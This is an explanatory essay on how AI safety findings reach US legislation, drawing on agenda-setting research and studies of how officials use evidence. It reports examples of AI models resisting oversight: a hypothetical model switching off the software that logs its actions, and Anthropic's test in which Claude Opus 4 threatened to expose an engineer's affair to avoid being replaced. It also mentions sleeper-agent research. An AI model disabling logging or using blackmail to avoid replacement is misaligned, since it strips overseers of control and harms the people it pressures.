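# When technical AI safety findings can reach lawmakers and when they cannot

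## The path from a safety finding to a law

A safety finding is a test result, an incident report or a reasoned expert warning about a hazard. Aviation, the chemical industry and public health have long produced such findings, and artificial intelligence now does too. Many AI findings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers and outside groups examine these models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A developer usually reports the results at release in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards.

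Some safety findings end up in a statute, but many change nothing. Political scientists who study agenda-setting, or how governments choose which issues to address, have long argued that timing explains a good part of the difference. A finding has a better chance if it arrives when officials are paying attention, someone has a workable proposal and the legislature can act. Party control and lobbying are rival explanations, though they often predict the same outcome as timing does.

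### From test result to enforcement

In a hypothetical example, a nonprofit testing group gives a frontier model access to a simulated company network and a long list of routine tasks. In 12 of 200 trials, the model switches off the software that logs its actions. The group wants a federal law that requires every developer to run this kind of test before releasing a model and to send the result to an agency.

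The first obstacle is publication. If testers got access to the model under a contract with its developer, the contract may let the developer delay or forbid release of the results. The testers may also hold back details that could help someone misuse the model. Even a published result can go unnoticed without anyone deciding against it. Reporters may cover another story, and a congressional aide with a full inbox may never open the report.

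Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the group needs a sponsor. The bill's text has to turn a result seen in 12 of 200 trials into a legal duty, and define which developers and models it covers, what counts as a test, and what the penalty is. The sponsor can lose interest at this stage. The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it forward. Most bills stop in committee, usually without being voted down.

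Party leaders control the floor schedule. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Both chambers must pass identical text before the two-year Congress ends, or the sponsor has to start again. Some sponsors therefore attach their measure to a bill that legislators treat as must-pass, such as the annual defence bill, but that bill's negotiators can remove it. The president can veto the result, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

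A signed statute may still contain little detail about logging software. It may instead direct an agency to define the required tests through rulemaking, the process of turning a statute into detailed, binding rules. The agency proposes a rule, collects public comments and issues a final version, often years later. Its leadership can neglect the work, White House reviewers can send a draft back, and companies can ask a court to strike the rule down. Once the rule is in place, enforcing it takes money, staff who can read a test report, and officials willing to open a case.

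In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) tried to measure how much more the later stages resist change in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They sorted decades of news stories, bills, laws and budgets by topic and calculated how sharply the figures moved from year to year. If an institution responds smoothly to events, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. If its rules hold change back until pressure builds up, most changes will be tiny and a few enormous. The statistic they used, L-kurtosis, is about 0.12 for a bell curve and higher for the second pattern.

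They concluded that friction rises from stage to stage in all three countries. The American numbers support a narrower conclusion, because statutes scored 0.25, slightly below *New York Times* coverage at 0.28, and only spending scored much higher, at 0.48 for programme budgets and 0.54 for total federal outlays. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports the same mix of small steps and rare jumps in the budgets of many Western democracies. Since enforcement depends on money, Congress could pass a law based on a safety finding and then fail to fund its enforcement.

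### Four degrees of uptake

Uptake is the use of a finding by lawmakers. It has four degrees, and the invented evaluation could reach any of them:

1. Lawmakers cite the finding. A senator mentions the 12 trials at a hearing.
2. The finding changes a text. A sponsor adds a testing duty to a draft bill because of the result.
3. The legislature enacts the text, with that duty still in it.
4. Officials apply the law. An agency demands the test reports and penalises a developer that fails to file them.

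Citation is the easiest degree of influence to observe but the weakest evidence of it, because a senator who has already decided how to vote can quote a finding in support. Changes to a bill's text are harder to trace because a drafter may borrow an idea without naming its source. A bill prompted by the 12 trials may also become law after negotiators have deleted the testing duty, in which case the finding reached only the second degree.

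### Kingdon's three streams

The most widely used account of when a subject reaches lawmakers comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) reports that he based it largely on documents and 240 interviews, and concentrated on health and transport policy in the United States. He started from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 after studying universities. In that model, organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer" (quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026) and do not work in order from problem to solution.

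Kingdon saw three streams that run largely independently of each other. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to regard as problems. Officials learn of them through indicators such as an unemployment rate, feedback on existing programmes, and focusing events. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Thomas Birkland later measured their effects. The 12 trials would be an indicator, and somebody has to argue that an indicator matters. Symbols can also draw attention to a problem. *From policy theory to application*, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, mentions Knut, a polar bear born in the Berlin Zoo who became a symbol of global warming.

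Proposals develop in the policy stream, among civil servants, academics, interest groups and consultants. Kingdon compared this stream to a "primeval soup" in which ideas mix, change and slowly become acceptable. A proposal survives only if it is technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values, and if decision-makers are receptive to it. The politics stream consists of the make-up of the government and legislature, interest group activity, and the national mood as politicians perceive it.

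A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. It can open on the problem side, after an accident or a worsening indicator, or on the political side, after an election or a shift in mood. In Kingdon's view, interest groups seldom open one because they mostly block or amend what is already under discussion. Someone still has to bring these three together while the window lasts. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, money or reputation in moving a subject up the agenda. Ken Livingstone did so as mayor of London when he staked his re-election on the congestion charge. Kingdon likened entrepreneurs to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because they have limited power over their circumstances.

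Attention can shift to a subject within days, but a workable proposal takes months or years to prepare. If the testing group starts drafting only after an incident has made logging software well known, attention will probably have moved on before the group finishes.

Incidents may also be the less common kind of opening. A 1998 study by Michael Howlett, one of the few quantitative tests that Cairney and Jones found, examined policy windows in Canada. Routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, were far more frequent than random ones. The study covers only one country, but it suggests that a group with a finding should watch the legislative calendar at least as closely as the news.

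### Long stillness and short attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why the same institutions leave a policy alone for decades and then overturn it. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, begins with the fact that governments have limited attention, so small communities of specialists handle most subjects out of public view. When one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on a favourable public image. Civilian nuclear power, for instance, was once associated with economic progress and technical skill. When the image breaks, newcomers get involved, Congress and the president take up the subject, and attention draws more attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, illustrate this with crime. In the late 1960s press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together.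 Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The theory adds to Kingdon's that the size of a response has no fixed relation to the size of the finding. Twelve bad trials might produce nothing one year and a statute the next. The theory also allows for a change of venue, since a group that fails in Congress may succeed in a state.

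In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage issue-attention cycle. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about a condition. Dramatic events then alarm the public, which is briefly confident that government can fix the problem. Next, people discover what a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangement. Interest declines as they grow discouraged, threatened or bored, and the subject then receives little attention apart from occasional revivals. However, the agencies and programmes created during the period of enthusiasm almost always persist. This is the important part of the theory for a safety finding, because public attention will fade and the finding's lasting influence depends on whether that attention has produced an institution.

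Downs worked from impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea against 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare the years before and after the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards. Organisations can change without any change of policy, but the pattern fits Downs's claim that attention to a subject does not fall back to its original level.

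### Testing the framework

Anyone who already knows that a law passed can find a policy window in the months before it. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis warned in 2016 that Kingdon's framework can become a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation". The concept explains nothing if scholars decide whether a window was open by looking at whether the law passed.

Reviews of the literature give the objection some support. Cairney and Jones report that Jones and other colleagues went through 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon's work and found 311 that applied it. Of those, 88 percent were qualitative and only 39 set out clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones themselves read 41 studies, most from a list that Zahariadis, a leading proponent, had picked to show the field at its best, and found three that tested hypotheses. One of the three, a survey on violence prevention in Texas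 schools, found the same people working on both problems and proposals, which counts against the idea of separate streams.

The literature has kept growing since. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 further applications from 2014 to 2022, with the yearly number rising from 19 to 59. This growth doesn't show that testing has improved, and some studies still derive propositions from cases. Fehsenfeld (2021), for example, drew seven conditions for forward-looking legislation in Congress from four case studies and left validating them on a larger sample to later research.

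Defenders of the framework concede much of this and have tried to make it falsifiable. Herweg and colleagues reduce it to the hypothesis that a subject is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur pushes, and they specify what a researcher must observe. For instance, the policy stream is ready when at least one proposal meets the conditions for survival, and the political stream is ready when an influential politician is working to assemble a majority. They also ask researchers to look for windows that opened and led to nothing, which is the most direct answer to the charge of hindsight. *Testing the Multiple Streams Framework in US State Legislatures* (DeLeo and Chow, 2024) applies the framework to a level of government that earlier studies had largely neglected, and *Using the Multiple Streams Framework to Connect Policy Adoption to Implementation*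 (Fowler, 2022) tests hypotheses about what happens after adoption as well as before it.

This reply works better for some windows than others. An election date is public long in advance, but for a window on the problem side, Herweg and colleagues want evidence that politicians thought the problem threatened their re-election, and researchers often get that from interviews and memoirs once the outcome is known. The hypothesis also covers only the agenda, and a subject can hold the attention of Congress for a year without coming to a vote.

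### US federal AI documents, 2016 to 2020

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) is an early application of Kingdon's ideas to AI. Schiff analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, some 2,300 pages in all, that the US government had listed as key to its AI strategy. Among other things, he recorded every paragraph that mentioned an event or an indicator of a problem.

The documents often mentioned events, but few of these involved harm. Forty of the 63 documents mentioned at least one economic, technical or geopolitical event, a category that included technical advances and expert concerns. Ten mentioned a scandal, a disaster or a protest. The first category made up nearly 96 percent of all mentions. By 2020 the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars, but the documents mention very few such incidents and almost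 never mention the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. General concern was still common, with 57 documents discussing AI in ethical terms.

Schiff defined an event much more broadly than Birkland did, and he coded the documents by himself. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, so incidents may have influenced legislators or the public without the documents showing it. He tentatively explains why some ethical concerns became concrete proposals more readily than others. Privacy seemed to have technical fixes, which made proposals look feasible, while proposals to reduce inequality conflicted with the priority American policy gives to innovation.

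## What makes a finding usable to lawmakers

A safety finding usually needs to meet four conditions before a crisis can help it. It has to be linked to something the government can do. Privacy proposals, for example, seem to have done well in the documents Schiff read because officials could see a fix. The finding also has to arrive while someone is still deciding, make a claim that a non-specialist can repeat accurately, and come from a source the lawmaker trusts.

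The hypothetical test with the logging software yields a clear claim, but the testing group would still need a committee working on AI, a bill that could include a testing requirement, and someone the committee's staff already trust to present the finding.

For decades, researchers have studied how officials use evidence, mostly in health and social policy. The main studies don't concern AI safety, so their results apply to it only in part.

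### Timing in officials' own accounts

*A systematic review of barriers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps officials use evidence and what stops them. Timing or opportunity appeared as a barrier in 42 of them, behind only poor access to research (63) and problems with its clarity, relevance or reliability (54). Timing also appeared as a help in 24 studies, far fewer than access (65) or collaboration (49).

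These figures count mentions, and people can mention a factor often even if it has little effect. Most of the studies reported what people perceived or remembered, and few relied on documents or direct observation. An official who disliked a study's conclusion may find it easier to tell an interviewer that the study came too late. The category also combines research that arrives after the decision with officials' lack of time to read it, and faster publication would solve only the first problem.

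Oliver and colleagues found only one study that named external events as a help in getting research used, although theories of agenda-setting suggest that accidents and other outside events should feature often. However, most of the literature they reviewed is about the ordinary use of health research, so it offers little evidence about what happens after a disaster.

The problems of access and timing are probably both worse for AI. A developer controls who can test its model before release and often holds the information needed to interpret a result. A health finding can stay true for decades, but a result about a frontier model describes a product the developer may replace within months. By the time a committee holds a hearing, the company may be able to say truthfully that it no longer sells the model.

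### Results that fit an existing routine

Strong evidence doesn't guarantee adoption, even when officials helped to produce it. Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioral Insights Team, an organisation that advises governments, ran 73 randomized trials with city departments across 30 US cities. Each tested a nudge, such as a reworded letter or email to residents. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up the trials and found that the cities had adopted the nudge in only 27 percent of cases.

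The cities adopted 30 percent of the changes that had a positive and statistically significant effect and 25 percent of those that had no effect or a negative one, a gap that chance could easily produce. A panel of 118 experts had predicted 47 and 11 percent, respectively. Adoption was much more common when the trial had altered a message that the city already sent. Cities adopted 14 of 21 such changes but only 6 of 52 new communications. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia, because a revised letter easily becomes part of the next mailing. The choice between existing and new messages was not random, so other differences may contribute, although the gap remained after a series of statistical checks.

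Legislatures and agencies have routines too, such as the annual defence bill or a form that companies already file. Adding a line to such a form is a much smaller request than creating a new licensing agency. The comparison with city letters is loose, though, because a city department can reword a letter without a vote and without costing any company money, whereas a testing duty for AI developers needs a majority and has opponents.

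Brazilian mayors responded more readily to evidence. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with a national association of municipalities. In the first, 764 local officials could spend part of an experimental budget to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. They were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36 on average, and more for large studies than for small ones. On average they moved their beliefs toward the result, although about a quarter did not change their minds.

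The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a convention. Hjort and colleagues invited about half of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. They checked 15 to 24 months later which municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a mayor's municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, compared with a rate of 32 percent in the control group. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across everyone invited was roughly four points.

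The Brazilian experiment by Hjort and colleagues is some of the best evidence that a finding can change what a government does, but it tested an unusually easy case. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, and a Brazilian mayor has considerable power to act alone. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would do as much for a difficult or expensive policy. They also acknowledge that a recommendation without research behind it might have worked as well. A senator convinced by a test result still has to persuade dozens of colleagues, whom developers may also be lobbying. For AI, the experiment mainly suggests that some leaders fail to act on a finding because nobody has told them about it.

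### Contact with congressional offices

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, ran a randomized trial on child and family policy with 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers. Staff in the treated offices first explained what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The organisers then introduced them to researchers in the relevant field who had trained to respond quickly. Offices in the control group received only publicly available research materials.

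Over the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Treated offices were about 23 percent more likely than control offices to introduce at least one such bill. In surveys, staff in the treated offices also valued research 7 percent more than control staff did as a way of understanding issues. The two groups did not differ in how much they valued using research to shape policy directly or to defend a position.

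The trial shows an effect at the second of the four degrees of uptake, where a text changes, but only in bills as introduced. It does not show that any of them became law. The measure was also broad, since a bill that merely called for a study counted as using research evidence. Still, both groups had access to written research, so the difference probably came from personal contact.

Crowley and colleagues think the method could work in other fields. For AI, the useful part may be that the trial started with what the office was already trying to do, whereas a testing group normally produces a result and then looks for an office that might want it. Experts without a stake in the bill are harder to find in AI, because many of the people best able to explain a test result work for companies that have one.

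Science and engineering fellows can also brief staff. They spend a year working in congressional offices, mostly for individual members. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024), a study of these fellows and the legislative staff around them, found that offices most often use science to support positions they already hold, and less often to form new policies. So a fellow who can read a system card may spend much of the time looking for a result that fits the member's bill. A testing group's first task is therefore to find a member whose existing position the result supports.

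State legislators also say they need help they can trust. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policymaking, all participants favoured creating or expanding independent research agencies. They also wanted more contact with universities, partly to rely less on lobbyists. These are stated preferences, and legislators who prefer lobbyists would have little reason to tell a researcher.

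### Party differences in citing science

A timely finding can still reach a committee whose majority rarely cites research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025) examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite scientific papers than those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the following two-year term.

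The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers appeared in documents from both sides, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party made no difference. The gap remained when Furnas and colleagues compared documents on the same subject. Two think tanks, one on the left and one on the right, cited 62 studies between them in their papers on the minimum wage, but only one of those studies was cited by both.

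Trust may be part of the reason. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among the Democrats, 96 percent at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of the Republicans.

These differences make it easy to mistake the effect of party control for the effect of timing. Suppose a committee ignores a test result in December and cites a similar one in February, after an election has changed its majority. An observer might think the second result was better timed, when the new committee chair made the difference. The study is also limited because it counts only citations. Republicans may rely on other forms of evidence that the data do not capture, although a preliminary check of hearing witnesses found no sign that Republicans lean more on people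 from outside universities and research.

AI safety may divide the parties less than the minimum wage does. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have sponsored AI legislation together in the Senate. But in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that computer science papers receive only 20 to 25 percent of the cross-party citations expected by chance, compared with about half for papers in economics or energy. Computer science covers much besides AI safety, so the figure is only a rough guide.

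Papers that both parties cite also tend to be older and are less often preprints (papers posted before peer review). AI safety research often appears as preprints or company reports, and much of it goes out of date quickly. In the 2025 study, even the papers that only one party's committees cited averaged about eight years old, and a test result that old would describe AI systems that hardly anyone still uses.

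### Channels for AI findings

The system card is the fastest channel, because it comes out with the model. Senator Britt and three other senators, two of the four from each party, argued in a public letter that disclosures about models help outside evaluators assess risks and governments make informed decisions. But the developer chooses what to test and report in a system card, so readers have reason to discount a good result. They can take a bad result more seriously, since the company had an incentive to leave it out.

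Members of Congress can also use a company's admissions against it. Representative Casar's office did this in a letter about the 2026 incidents, quoting Anthropic's account of how its model had reasoned. Officials may well discount Anthropic's test results, too, if they accept the Pentagon's designation of the company as a national security risk. The Pentagon made that designation while US troops were using Anthropic's Claude models, according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon's Decision*, from Senator Kelly's office.

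The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reaches lawmakers more slowly. It summarises existing research for many governments at once, and no particular legislature is waiting for it, so somebody has to bring its contents into a local debate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) did a little of this by borrowing the international report's definition of artificial general intelligence. Bengio was also an outside reviewer of the California report's draft.

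Unlike most findings, the California report had a reader and a purpose from the start, because Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for it. He made the request in September 2024 to three experts at the state's universities and a think tank. They published a draft the following March and a final version in June 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues also addressed the argument, often used against safety findings, that legislators should wait for proof of harm. They wrote that the science of AI is too immature for the standards of evidence used in medicine. In their view, policymakers should also consider simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Under that standard, the 12 bad trials would be admissible as evidence even though the network was simulated. But such a broad standard could also admit weak forecasts, and it doesn't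 specify how much weight a legislator should give each kind of evidence. They took no position on any bill, but they recommended outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system, all of which a drafter could turn into law.

Testimony brings a finding directly to members, who can ask what it means. On 25 July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee discussed principles for regulation as part of its *Oversight of A.I* (2023) hearing series. The witnesses were Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Information reported that the senators seemed surprisingly up to date. Blumenthal, for example, asked about safety brakes for AutoGPT, an early AI agent. Such a specific question suggests his staff had prepared him well.

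At a Senate hearing in September 2025, parents described what had happened to their children after the children used chatbots, according to *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, calls it the lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety and lists three parents alongside representatives of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. Parents can name a child, a product and a company. A laboratory test usually has no victim, so witnesses who present one have to persuade senators that the behaviour could occur outside the laboratory. The experts at the hearing could add some idea of how common the problem is, which individual accounts lack.

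Whistleblowers can supply results that a developer or agency has decided not to publish. They risk their jobs, and lawmakers often can't check what they say without documents. Bommasani and colleagues therefore paired whistleblower protection with legal protection for outside testers, who could confirm or refute a claim by examining the model. Anonymous sources can also reveal trouble inside a testing body, as happened in the United States in autumn 2026.

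### The US government's testing centre

A government testing body could in principle combine a company's access to models with an outsider's independence. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and took its current name in 2026. It evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and has a part in the Trump administration's framework for testing them before release.

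In October 2026, Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

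ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, added that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The story also described a struggling organisation. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research.

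Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A worrying result might reach the president within hours and lead to a phone call to the developer, without Congress ever learning of it.

The centre was never fully independent of the White House, since the Commerce Secretary answers to the president. But an agency in the executive branch can still publish unwelcome results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which ABC News cites as an example, is also part of a federal department, and it crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. Regular publication may therefore matter more to lawmakers than where the centre sits in government, although staff who work closely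 with the president's advisers may find it harder to publish something embarrassing.

### The blackmail test in Congress

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, described a staged test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it in service. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement.

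The result reached Congress the next month, at a House hearing on AI competition with China. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi quotes a summary of the hearing by AI policy writer Peter Wildeford. According to the summary, Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic paper in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". He also raised research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before they activate. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was among the witnesses. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a rogue AI army. This second-hand summary is enough to show that a member raised the test, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

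The finding met three of the four conditions. It was only weeks old, Dunn could state it in a sentence, and it came from the company that made the model, one of whose founders was there as a witness to answer for it. But it had no link to legislation. The hearing took place before the House select committee on China, which can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send a bill to the floor. The test was therefore cited, the first degree of uptake, but could go no further in that committee.

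A short, vivid claim also loses its qualifications easily. Citizen Portal summarises a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders at which a speaker described a very similar experiment, in which an AI found evidence of an executive's affair and used it to avoid being shut down. Its summary presents the episode as a demonstration that an agent can find and exploit human weaknesses by itself. To judge how likely the behaviour is in ordinary use, a listener would need to know how tightly the testers had constrained the scenario.

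Later in 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a more suitable bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In a 2026 statement on Capitol Releases, Blumenthal argued that a failure at OpenAI showed the need for the independent audits the bill would require. He could connect the failure to an existing bill, a link that Dunn's question lacked.

CAISSI's unpublished evaluations are the closest comparison among findings that did not reach lawmakers. The centre also tests frontier models, and its results should carry at least as much weight as Anthropic's because it has no product to sell. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped appearing, but they had no result to quote or scenario to ask a witness about. The comparison is imperfect because outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished work contained anything as alarming as blackmail, but publication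 still explains much of the difference. Anthropic chose to publish; no federal law in May 2025 required it to include the test in its system card.

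## Which accidents and incidents change the legislative agenda

Many safety laws follow disasters, but the American political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied since the 1990s why many other disasters don't change the law. His findings are relevant to a dispute about AI. Some people expect a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe, to push governments into action, while others think it would change little.

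### Birkland's studies of disasters

Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea of a focusing event so that he could measure it. The event must still be sudden and rare, but it need not have caused harm yet, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021). The actual or possible harm must fall on a particular place or group of people. Officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time, so the company or agency responsible has little time to prepare its account before outsiders start asking questions. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

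In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. As part of his evidence, he coded testimony to congressional committees for what witnesses talked about, whether they referred to a specific disaster, and their attitude to policy. A count of hearings would have shown that Congress was interested but not which issues it was discussing.

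In a later lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) listed five things that should make a disaster more prominent: press coverage, deaths and damage, its scope, the number of voices discussing it, and the attitudes they express. This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Birkland's explanation was that earthquakes involve more politics and that ideas about what the government should do matter more for them.

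The testimony suggests that a disaster by itself does little to promote prevention. Witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, while those who mentioned none talked mainly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about relief whether or not they mentioned a specific hurricane. So a hearing soon after a disaster may be more about paying for the damage than preventing it next time, and prevention may come up only if someone was already working on it.

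Earthquakes had such people. Congress created the federal earthquake programme in 1977 but no equivalent for wind hazards until 2004. Within four years of the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, California passed laws on building near faults, hospital safety and a permanent seismic safety commission. Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state law, Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992 and revealed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes.

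He gives several reasons for the contrast. A large community of seismologists and engineers pressed for a national earthquake programme, while the equivalent community for hurricanes was small. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, which makes people dread it more, whereas a hurricane warning gives them time to leave. Several large earthquakes also struck the same state, so officials there could apply the lessons of one before the next. Finally, engineers can do much of the work of making buildings resist earthquakes, but reducing hurricane damage depends on generally unpopular limits on land use.

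Birkland links the 1977 law to several disasters, including earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and China in 1975, and credits President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, and Senator Alan Cranston with helping to keep the subject on the agenda. This evidence is fairly loose, because a law passed 13 years after an earthquake can have many causes, and Birkland already knew which laws had passed when he matched them to earthquakes. Still, the history suggests that a well-organised profession can use a disaster that happened long ago or far away.

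### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been deadlocked on oil spill legislation for 14 years, partly over whether federal law should override stricter state liability rules. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Birkland attributes the end of the deadlock to public outrage over damage everybody could see.

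The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, was also sudden, rare and frightening. Part of a reactor core melted in March 1979, but little radiation escaped. In Birkland's account, the accident had fewer concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised. Even without a major statute, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning.

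The clearest difference between the oil spill and Three Mile Island is how visible the harm was. A photograph of oil on a beach needs no interpretation and can persuade people who have never thought about tankers. The damaged reactor core at Three Mile Island was out of sight, so the public had to rely on experts to say how close it came to disaster, and the experts disagreed.

People also need someone to blame. Birkland lists three explanations that circulated after the Alaskan spill: an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. The choice of explanation mattered because nobody can regulate an act of God. Companies under pressure often blame someone else, as the restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers after a food-poisoning outbreak and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor after a crash. Another defence is that nobody could have foreseen the event, which DeLeo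 and colleagues say moves responsibility from human error to chance.

An organised group has to be ready to use the event. In the earthquake case, scientists and engineers did this work between disasters as well as after them. The long deadlock over oil spills helped in 1989, because legislators had already argued over the main provisions for years.

Finally, the event has to occur in a policy field that is not already split into hostile camps. Opponents of nuclear power could treat Three Mile Island as proof that reactors were dangerous, while supporters could reply that the containment building had held. School shootings, a more recent example, attract a great deal of attention but seldom change policy, as DeLeo and colleagues note. In a divided field, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda.

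These two cases cannot show which condition matters most, because the *Exxon Valdez* spill met all of them and Three Mile Island did not meet at least two. DeLeo and colleagues cite O'Donovan (2017), who found that isolated events tend not to open policy windows and that change comes from accumulated experience. The *Exxon Valdez* spill may have had such a large effect partly because Congress had been discussing earlier spills since the 1970s.

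### Slow and invisible harms

In 2021 DeLeo, Birkland and two colleagues concluded that COVID-19, which many commentators had called a focusing event, met only part of Birkland's definition of the term. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, it was not limited to one place, and officials knew about it before the public did. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up its emergency management structure on 7 January 2020, but widespread press coverage began only in February and March.

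Yet the pandemic took over the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues compared quarterly case numbers for several new diseases with the number of entries about them in the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. They report almost 70 percent more entries for every 1.7 million additional COVID-19 cases worldwide, although a coefficient of that size in this kind of model normally means that entries roughly double. For avian influenza, they report about a third more entries for every eight additional human cases. The COVID-19 estimate rests on nine months of data, and these are correlations, but attention clearly did not rise in proportion to the number of people infected. Avian influenza alarmed Congress mainly because it might have become a pandemic.

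Congress passed 11 laws in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, the first of them two days after its introduction, but none was designed to prevent another pandemic. They paid for economic relief, testing and care, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. Similarly, in the hearings on specific earthquakes that Birkland studied, witnesses mostly discussed relief.

DeLeo and colleagues therefore replaced the sharp division between focusing events and indicators with a continuum. They sorted problems by how quickly signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last.

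| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last several months to more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs accumulate gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: US policymakers paid little attention | Avian influenza: officials had time to prepare, and did some preparation |
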